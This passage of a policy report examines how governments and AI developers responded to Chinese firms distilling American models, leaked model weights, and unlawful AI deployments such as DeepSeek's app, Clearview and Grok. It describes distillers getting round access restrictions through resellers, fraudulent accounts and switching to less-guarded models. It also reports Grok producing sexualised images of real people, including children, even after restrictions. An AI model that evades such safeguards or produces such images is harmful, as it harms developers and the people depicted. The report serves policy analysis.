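| 2023 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |

The figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Planned visits almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the policy did. BIS had already approved 146 visits in the two preceding years, when China was supposedly allowing none, and the auditors found few that had not taken place. Most of the 146 were probably in Hong Kong.

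The end of China's coronavirus lockdowns may have helped to keep the number of visits high in 2023, but it cannot explain how the change began. China abandoned most of its restrictions on 7 December 2022, the day after Estevez had reported better cooperation. The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) nevertheless reports that Axelrod dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns.

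Cooperation may also have started to improve before the announcement. On 7 October, the day BIS published the policy, it removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. Either BIS verified them without visits, or China's refusal was less complete than Axelrod told Congress. The deadline still probably explains much of the increase, because it gave the ministry a reason to act by a certain date, and the ministry seems to have done so.

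Better access did not necessarily mean better compliance. Shepardson (2023) reported that 25 of 28 entities came off the list after checks in late 2022, while about three-quarters of checks worldwide had favourable results. The ministry may have admitted inspectors first to the firms it expected to pass. BIS also made poor use of the access it gained. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 visits planned over the five years were still open in its records, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 cases BIS had not added parties with unsatisfactory results to its internal watch list.

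The policy remains in force, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, but its second deadline has become less threatening. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) cites sources who said officials had approved more than 100 additions but held them back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A Chinese official who noticed this would have had less reason than in 2022 to arrange a visit within 60 days.

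### Chinese cyber theft from 2014 to 2018

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies and a trade union. According to the indictment, one of them stole designs for power-plant pipes from Westinghouse while the nuclear company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues.

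A criminal charge counts as a sanction in this report, but no officer ever stood trial, so the indictment's practical effect was to name the officers publicly and make it risky for them to travel. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used the trade secrets they stole. At the end of August, less than a month before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, the press reported that officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies.

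China sent a senior security official to Washington for several days of talks. On 25 September Xi and Obama announced that their countries would refrain from commercial cyber theft. The announcement came 16 months after the indictments but less than four weeks after the reports of coming sanctions.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese. Press accounts of the report put the drop at roughly 90% in about two years. The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said that China was violating the agreement. The following month prosecutors charged two hackers who they said worked with China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

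China was also reorganising its armed forces. At the end of 2015 Xi moved the army's hacking units into a new service, the Strategic Support Force, and the ministry took over much of the commercial espionage. The army's units may have hacked less for a while as their commanders, offices and tasks changed. The ministry's hackers were also better at avoiding detection, so some of the apparent fall may be due to theft that FireEye missed.

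The dates do not fully support either explanation. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before either the promise or the new service. It came soon after the indictments, but also during Xi's campaign against corruption in the army, which threatened officers who hacked for private profit. FireEye mentioned military reform, public exposure and American pressure without choosing among them.

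The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese attacks on Russian industry almost tripled in 2016. If disruption were the main cause, hacking should have fallen against all countries. The increase suggests that Chinese hackers could still work and had moved to other targets, although Kaspersky and FireEye had different customers and counted different things. The return of theft fits both explanations, because by then the ministry had had time to settle into its new role and relations with Washington were deteriorating. Tariffs alone are a poor explanation for the return, because the US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that the theft was continuing, and the first American tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect only after that.

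American pressure probably produced Xi's promise. A military reorganisation would not have required him to make a public commitment in Washington, or to send his security official on an urgent visit while sanctions were under discussion. The pressure's effect on the amount of theft is much less certain. At best, the threat of sanctions partly reduced theft for two or three years. That could still help an AI developer whose weights become outdated within a year, but not one whose weights had already been stolen.

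### A mechanism but no average

A detailed history can show a mechanism at work if the records cover each step. The Chinese end-use checks are the best example here. The ministry controlled the visits, its firms stood to lose supplies on a known date, and visits became possible as that date approached. The same deadline seems to have failed with Russian firms, which had little trade left to protect, so the mechanism may depend on how much trade is at stake. In Syria, the records are evidence against such a mechanism, since nothing Assad did in the three and a half years after he lost his vote suggests that he was trying to get it back.

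These histories cannot show how often such a mechanism works, because nobody has a complete list of the deadlines and warnings that governments have issued. If governments had set deadlines like the one of October 2022 in 20 disputes and the target had given way in two, a historian who studied only those two might conclude that deadlines work and recommend them, although they had failed in the other 18. The histories could also understate the success rate, because a government that gives way to a private warning usually does not want to publicise it.

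Adding more famous cases would not solve the problem, because disputes become famous for reasons connected with their outcome. North Korea, for example, is well known partly because it eventually built a bomb. A government considering a deadline for access to a foreign data centre can use the Chinese case to work out whose permission inspectors would need and what that authority might want to protect. But it would have to estimate its chance of success from other evidence, and there is very little such evidence for a major power.

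## The record on AI model theft in 2025 and 2026

The US-China dispute over distillation adds some evidence about how a major power reacts to mild pressure. Since February 2026, American developers and officials have responded repeatedly to Chinese firms whose government defends them, mostly with warnings or public accusations. The restrictions aimed specifically at distillation came from the developers, which closed accounts and made their models harder to copy.

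Suspicion of Chinese developers began earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free model that appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that in 2024 Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. But in March 2026, according to Just Security, firms that distilled American models still faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

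The table lists the main responses of 2026.

| Date | Who responded | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Accusation in a memo to a House committee |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Public naming and account closures |
| 23 April | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Memorandum NSTM-4, without penalties |
| 24 April | State Department | Beijing and the three firms Anthropic named | Diplomatic warnings |
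| Reported 18 June | Commerce Department | DeepSeek | Entity List designation, considered but withheld |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Accusation to a Senate committee |
| July | Commerce Department | Chinese regulators | Private warning at talks in Chengdu |
| 21–23 July | White House and Treasury | Moonshot, and Chinese developers generally | Public naming and threats of sanctions |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA | Six Chinese developers | Public naming, with advice to American companies on defence |
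| 19 November | Commerce Department | Companies headquartered in China that rent large amounts of computing abroad | Licensing rule for their suppliers |

### What the developers disclosed

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complained of distillation in February. Google said that one campaign against its Gemini model had used more than 100,000 prompts, according to Computer Weekly. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reported that Google did not name a group. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

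Anthropic's account was the most detailed of the three, as Toner (2026) told the Senate in April. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of these firms, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, which it based on technical records and, in some cases, on what other companies had seen. Outsiders could not check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accused, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

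Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms reached it through resellers. Anthropic closed the accounts it identified, but new ones replaced them within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). That is more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three firms combined.

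### A memorandum and diplomatic warnings

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the government would share information with American developers about who was distilling their models and how, help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against the distillers.

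None of this changed a Chinese developer's access or legal position. Just Security noted that the steps taken in April did not yet impose consequences, and IAPS called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable. Uncertainty about competition law also stood in the way of the promise to help companies coordinate, because it made developers reluctant to share information about distillers. Just Security asked the antitrust authorities to reassure developers, as they had done in 2014 for cybersecurity information.

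The State Department reportedly told American diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. President Donald Trump was due to visit Beijing the following month, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he was expected to seek economic concessions there.

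Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping seems to have held back a stronger measure. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had kept Chinese firms off the Entity List before the meeting to avoid raising tensions. A withheld listing can still put pressure on a firm that knows what would revive the threat, but the reported reason for withholding this one was relations with Beijing, which DeepSeek does not control. And DeepSeek would have been listed for supporting China's military and intelligence services, so giving up distillation would not have addressed the complaint.

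### Talks and threats in July

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July made the dispute more public. K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and anyone could download it. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He did not explain how the government knew this. On 23 July Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft.

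Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. This complaint requires a different remedy from the one about distillation, because Moonshot could stop either practice and continue the other.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and said its threats had no factual or legal grounds, according to The Indian Express. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests.

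In calmer, private talks with the Commerce Department in Chengdu that month, Chinese regulators did not rule out acting against intellectual property theft. That left room for a deal on false identities and fraudulent accounts, which Beijing could condemn without giving up distillation. The public threats probably made such a deal harder, because any later enforcement by Beijing would have looked like giving in.

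### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.AI), and listed the models each firm had allegedly used. Moonshot's list had 18, including Fable, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

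The advisory also included guidance for American companies on how to recognise distillation and make it harder, as summarised in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. This guidance could help restrict distillers' access even if being named had no effect on them.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It now promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. The accusation alone did not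 trigger countermeasures, because the ministry had threatened them only in response to future action against those companies.

### Restrictions on models and computing

Developers were also doing more than closing accounts. In February Anthropic described systems for detecting coordinated activity across many accounts, and said it was sharing technical information with other developers and cloud providers. It had tightened identity checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused. It was also working on changes that would make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for ordinary customers.

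The Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas computing on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It restricts the computing power that Chinese companies rent but not their access to American models. Operators that already provided such computing have 90 days to obtain permission. According to VOA, the department confirmed in guidance of 1 December that the deadline for some of them is 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case. A Chinese developer may therefore keep some of its overseas computing.

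Officials issued the rule two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were expected to meet. Concern for relations with Beijing had reportedly stopped a listing in the spring but did not stop this rule, perhaps because a scandal at Nvidia had greatly increased pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls.

The rule limits distillers only indirectly. It applies even to developers that have never used an American model, and a distiller that stops is still subject to it. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. Even if that is right, the rule makes distillation harder without giving firms a reason to stop.

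### Measures taken for other reasons

Other American measures affected the same companies for reasons unrelated to distillation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts defence procurement. The Pentagon cited Alibaba's indirect affiliation with the body that supervises Chinese state-owned companies and its projects with the industry ministry (Holland & Knight, 2026). Alibaba said the designation had "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

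The Entity listing of Megaspeed on 23 November, along with six other Southeast Asian companies, followed suspicions of chip diversion.

Counting these measures as responses to distillation would overstate how much pressure Washington has put on the distillers. It was also offering some of them more access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 such chips to Alibaba, though none of the chips it had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then.

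### Conduct after the accusations

Anthropic publicly named Moonshot and closed its accounts in February. If the American claims are true, public naming did not stop Moonshot from distilling Fable, which Anthropic released months later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is consistent with the White House's claim. Moonshot said that K3's performance did not come from distillation, which is a narrower denial than saying it never distilled an American model.

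The total number of suspicious exchanges also rose, from the 16 million Anthropic counted in February to the nearly 200 million it reported in September. The later figure covers more firms, and Anthropic had probably become better at detection, so distillation may have grown less than twelvefold, but the figures show no sign of a decline.

Zhipu had been on the Entity List for about 18 months when, according to the US agencies, it extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models. That is a reason not to expect too much from a listing. But Zhipu was listed for military work, so its case does not show how it would have reacted to a listing that it could have ended by giving up distillation.

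The accusations did not obviously drive customers away either. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models, Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks up to 6 September, starting the week after the White House memorandum. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its users may care more about price than other buyers do. In earlier research, publicly naming a firm worked when it reached people who could put pressure on the firm. In this case, many customers gained from cheap models, and the Chinese government took the firms' side.

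The warnings may have had one small effect, prompting Chinese developers to ask the industry ministry for guidance on using foreign models. The single unnamed source for the request attributed it to the growing political sensitivity of distillation. Asking for guidance shows concern, but a firm could ask and continue as before.

### What Reuters found about delays

The best evidence that any measure worked is a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times carried. It attributes delays at Zhipu and Moonshot to two different causes, and some of those delays have not happened yet.

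| Claim | Source | Has it happened? | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu had not released GLM-5.5 in November as planned | Two unnamed people | Yes, as of 26 November | Partly safeguards, according to one of them |
| GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later | One of the same people | No, a forecast | The computing rule |
| Moonshot's development has slowed | One unnamed person | Yes, by an unstated amount | Safeguards |
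| Moonshot's six-month release interval could double or more | A different unnamed person | No, a forecast | Loss of all overseas computing |

The delay so far had been short. Reuters published its report in late November, and one source said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. Moonshot had not missed a release. It published major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would be due around January 2027. One source's estimate of mid-2027 assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, which depends partly on licence decisions that the Commerce Department may not make until February.

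Safeguards are a plausible cause of Zhipu's delay, but there are others. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), roughly four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model underlying Zhipu's 23 November release. The larger model is harder to train, especially for a company that has been on the Entity List since 2025. An employee might also prefer to blame American safeguards for a missed date. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

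Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that he expected safeguards to slow smaller updates first, and computing limits to slow the large training runs behind flagship models. He expected this because the initial training on a vast body of text takes the most computing power, while another model's answers are most useful later, when developers refine the model for particular tasks. Zhipu's experience does not quite match this prediction, since it released an update while its flagship was late. Either safeguards also slow the refining of a flagship, or the delay had more to do with computing than the source suggested.

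The claim that safeguards slowed Moonshot is stronger in one respect, because its source also said that Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distill. If this is true, safeguards restrict access, but a distiller can get around them by moving to a developer with weaker ones. The competition-law problem that Just Security described then matters a great deal, because one developer's better safeguards partly shift the distillation to other developers.

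No published document confirms any of these effects. Reuters' earlier review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents shows that using US AI models to train Chinese ones is widespread (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026). In an April 2025 paper, for instance, Alibaba's researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material for their own. But such papers cannot show whether later safeguards reduced the practice, or whether anyone used fraudulent accounts to obtain the models' answers.

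The computing rule took effect while developers were still strengthening their safeguards, so if a model is late in 2027, it will be harder to tell which of the two caused the delay. In response to the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe, where the same licence threshold applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could eventually make China less vulnerable to such restrictions.

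### Whether better defences are enough

In March, an article in Just Security argued that only government penalties could change the distillers' incentives, because a firm gains a lot from distillation and loses almost nothing when a few of its accounts are closed. The article proposed starting with an Entity List designation, then adding restrictions on cloud computing and freezing the assets of the individuals responsible, and finally freezing the companies' own assets. Each step would have clear conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable commitment to stop distilling and close the fraudulent accounts.

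Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, gives developers more of the responsibility. He calls their interfaces "embarrassingly porous" and says that a company that wants the government to treat its models as strategic assets should protect them accordingly. He would use sanctions only as a backstop, and only against fraud and the deliberate evasion of security controls. He thinks existing law is adequate for this, and he would keep distillation itself legal.

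The case for penalties was stronger in March than it is now. It rested largely on how quickly distillers replaced closed accounts, but newer safeguards also make the answers harder to obtain or use. Suppose a developer needs a million usable answers. If 80% of the answers it collects are usable, it must send 1.25 million queries. If safeguards reduce that share to 20%, it must send 5 million, which costs four times as much and gives the defender more chances to notice the copying. These safeguards can work even if nobody knows who is behind the account.

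Safeguards also carry less risk of retaliation. A Just Security article warns that Beijing could respond to sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and that the United States has little buffer against this. Blocking suspicious queries gives China much less to retaliate against. But a developer has to keep improving its defences for as long as anyone wants to copy its models, and the reported move to Google and Meta suggests that one company's success has limited value.

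The proposal for penalties is untested because the US government has not yet tried listing a developer for distillation with an offer to remove it once the distillation stops. Warnings and unrelated listings have failed, but that does not show that this approach would fail.

Fedasiuk also sees a problem for any penalty, because the evidence has come mainly from the companies that complain. He proposes that a government body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, learn to verify distillation independently. The September advisory officially backed the accusations but did not create a process for accused firms to answer them.

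The two sides also disagree about how much stopping distillation would achieve. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering and model design. Fedasiuk agrees with them and expects stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without halting it. If he is right, even a fully successful response would produce delays of the kind Reuters described, so officials should not judge the response by whether China catches up.

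### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

American authorities have had more success against an insider within their reach. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google in California, began copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. According to the indictment, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded one of his own.

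Google's first response was mild. In December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded files while in China, and an investigator questioned him. According to the indictment, he claimed he wanted a record of his work, denied that he planned to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He did not mention the far larger number of files he had copied earlier. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access and found the earlier uploads.

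The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, and prosecutors charged him in March. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison.

The prosecution succeeded because Ding was still in California. A Just Security article predicts that charges against people in China would be difficult to enforce. The verdict also came almost four years after Ding began copying, long enough for much AI hardware to become out of date. A promise to delete is poor protection. Google asked Ding for a signed statement but could not tell what he still had until it searched its own records.

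### When weights get out

Ding took no model weights. The intruders at Fireworks AI in October 2026 may have taken some, but it is too early to tell whether any response worked.

Two older leaks show how little an owner can do once weights are public. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing copies. In January 2024 somebody published an older model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it, and suggested only that whoever posted it might credit the company.

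Neither model was the most capable of its time, and LLaMA's smallest version had only 7 billion parameters. Within days of the leak, programmers had it running on an ordinary laptop, so restricting access to advanced chips would not have stopped them. Chip and cloud restrictions would matter more against a thief who took a model with several trillion parameters, because running it at a useful speed would require a large group of advanced chips.

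## The record on unlawful AI deployment

Unlawful deployment is easier to see than theft because someone has to run the system. The targets have also been more varied. Since 2020, authorities have acted against a Chinese chatbot, an American firm with no office in Europe, police forces, a social network and the leading American developers. Regulators found a breach of the law in some of these cases and have only asked questions in others. In one case, the government never publicly claimed that the company had broken a rule.

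| Case | Rule at issue, and whether anyone has established a breach | Measures, in order | Time until the target changed its conduct | Responder's hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app, Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law; urgent order before a full inquiry | Questions, order to stop processing data | App left the stores a day after the questions | App stores |
| DeepSeek's app, South Korea, 2025 | Korean privacy law; regulator found breaches | Questions, agreed suspension, recommendations | About two weeks to suspend downloads, ten more to return | App stores, and a market DeepSeek wanted |
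| Clearview AI, Europe, since 2021 | EU data protection law; several regulators found breaches | Notices, orders, fines, daily penalty | No sign of compliance | Almost none |
| Police forces that used Clearview | Data protection law; regulators found breaches | Inquiry, then a fine, reprimand or recommendations | Use stopped before the rulings | Full jurisdiction |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | EU platform law and national laws; EU case undecided | Retention order, blocks, investigations | First limit after 8 days, a broader one after 14 | Network blocks, app stores, EU fines |
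| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Export controls; no breach alleged | Binding directive | Same day | Full jurisdiction |
| Intrusions by developers' own agents, 2026 | EU AI Act and other laws; reach disputed | Information requests, inquiries | Companies paused some work before any order | EU market; home jurisdiction in the US |

The response times are not directly comparable, because a company can switch off a model in minutes but needs much longer to find and delete data it has already passed on. A quick response therefore partly reflects how easy the demand was to meet.

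### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected and where they kept it, and gave them 20 days to answer. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

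The app had left the stores before the order was issued, so the order cannot explain its removal. People who had already installed the app could reportedly still use it. The order was an emergency measure, so it did not settle whether DeepSeek had broken the law. The authority justified the order by calling the companies' reply insufficient.

South Korea's privacy commission sent DeepSeek its own questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the country, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February. The website and existing copies of the app kept working. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It also found that DeepSeek had passed the text of users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.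 The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete those prompts, establish a legal basis for its foreign transfers, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. The app returned to the app stores on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension began.

Korea may have been able to act mildly because DeepSeek had already decided to cooperate. Before Italy issued its order, DeepSeek denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it, but it accepted Korea's authority before the commission proposed anything harsh. The contrast seems to favour the Korean approach, which left part of the service running and gave DeepSeek a clear way to return, but that approach may not be what caused DeepSeek to cooperate.

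DeepSeek did deal with Italy's competition regulator, which opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it can invent facts. The regulator later closed the case in return for binding commitments to improve the warning. A clearer warning costs very little, while deleting data is more expensive and harder to check. The Korean commission had no easy way to confirm that the prompts were gone from servers in China.

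Both countries depended on two American companies, Apple and Google, to keep the app unavailable. In June 2025, after DeepSeek had ignored a request to comply or withdraw the app, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported it to both companies' app stores as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Regulators may have leverage over a product's distributor even when they have none over its foreign developer.

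### Clearview AI and the police forces that used it

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and built a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. European regulators held that the company had no legal basis for turning people's photographs into searchable facial data.

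France's data protection authority escalated its response to Clearview in steps. In November 2021 it gave the company two months to stop collecting French residents' data and to delete what it had. Clearview did not respond. In October 2022 the authority fined it €20 million, repeated the order and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after another two months. In April 2023 it demanded a further €5.2 million, equivalent to 52 days of delay. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines and penalties total about €96 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. The company called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said it had neither a place of business nor customers in the European Union.

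Each step failed because nobody could collect the money from Clearview. A daily penalty is a strong incentive for a company with a European bank account, but for Clearview it only added to the uncollected fines. Britain struggled even to establish that it had authority over the company. Its regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back, so more than three years after the fine, no court had ruled on whether Clearview should pay it.

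Clearview behaved differently in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data, and in May 2022 the company accepted a settlement, enforceable by an American judge, that barred it from selling its database to most private businesses nationwide.

Regulators had more success with the police forces that had used Clearview. Swedish officers ran searches from autumn 2019 to March 2020, some without their managers' approval. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered the force to train its staff and, where confidentiality rules allowed, to inform the people whose data it had given to Clearview. Finland's regulator reprimanded the national police that September for a trial of Clearview by a unit investigating child abuse. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police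 first told Canada's privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview, which was untrue. In June 2021 the commissioner found that the force had broken the law. The force disputed the finding but agreed to follow the commissioner's recommendations, although the commissioner had no power to order it to.

These rulings are better evidence than most cases in this field because they establish breaches by public bodies, but they are weaker evidence that enforcement stopped the use of Clearview. The Swedish police had stopped almost a year before the fine, soon after newspapers exposed the company in early 2020, and the Canadian force lost access when Clearview left Canada that July. The regulators did obtain new training and new procedures for approving such tools, but they could not undo the searches. The Swedish and Finnish regulators ordered the police to have the data deleted, but deletion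 depended on Clearview, which had shown little interest in what European regulators wanted.

The police also had little reason to resist, because they had hardly begun to rely on the tool. A force that had built its investigations around face searches might have fought much harder. The size of the fine probably made little difference, since fining a public body moves money from one public account to another. Publicity and the force's duty to obey the law probably mattered more.

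### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to counts cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

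On 8 January X introduced its first restriction, limiting the feature to paying subscribers. The same day the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order stopped X from discarding evidence but did not change the service. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general did so on 14 January. Also on 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described its new safeguards to them.

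X changed the product four days after the first block, so the pressure probably worked. It is impossible to tell which part of it worked, because several authorities acted in the same week, American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and much of the change applied worldwide, including in countries that had done nothing. The change was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, often telling it that the people pictured had not consented, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In a second round at the end of January, after Malaysia had lifted its block, it did so for 29 of 43.

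The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission suspects X failed to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and failed to send the Commission a risk report beforehand. The Commission could impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes, or accept commitments from X and close the case, according to HuffPost Greece's *Νέα έρευνα της Κομισιόν για το X και το Grok*. The case still had no outcome on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened.

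The breach therefore remains an allegation, though Vergnolle makes a good case for it. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to assess Grok, whether as part of X or as a related system. If platforms may choose which of their services to assess, they could leave out the most dangerous one.

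An earlier fine had evidently not made X careful. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrections on 15 July 2026. X proposed them despite strong support from the US government, which had responded to the fine by imposing sanctions on a former European commissioner and four other Europeans (Mediafax's *UE critică dur programul Grok al lui Elon Musk*) and later joined Elon Musk's court challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). A firm can evidently contest a fine with its government's help and still correct the fault, if it wants to keep its European users.

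Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Regulators can now object to the tool itself without having to prove that a platform managed its risks badly. Vergnolle doubts that another rule will achieve much if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones.

### How fast a directive shut down two models

The quickest response in the table was not based on an established violation. Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*). The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

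Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not mention. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the company did not try to separate customers by nationality. Doing so would have been difficult because if a business built Fable into a tool for its staff, Anthropic would see the business's account but not the nationality of the employee using the tool.

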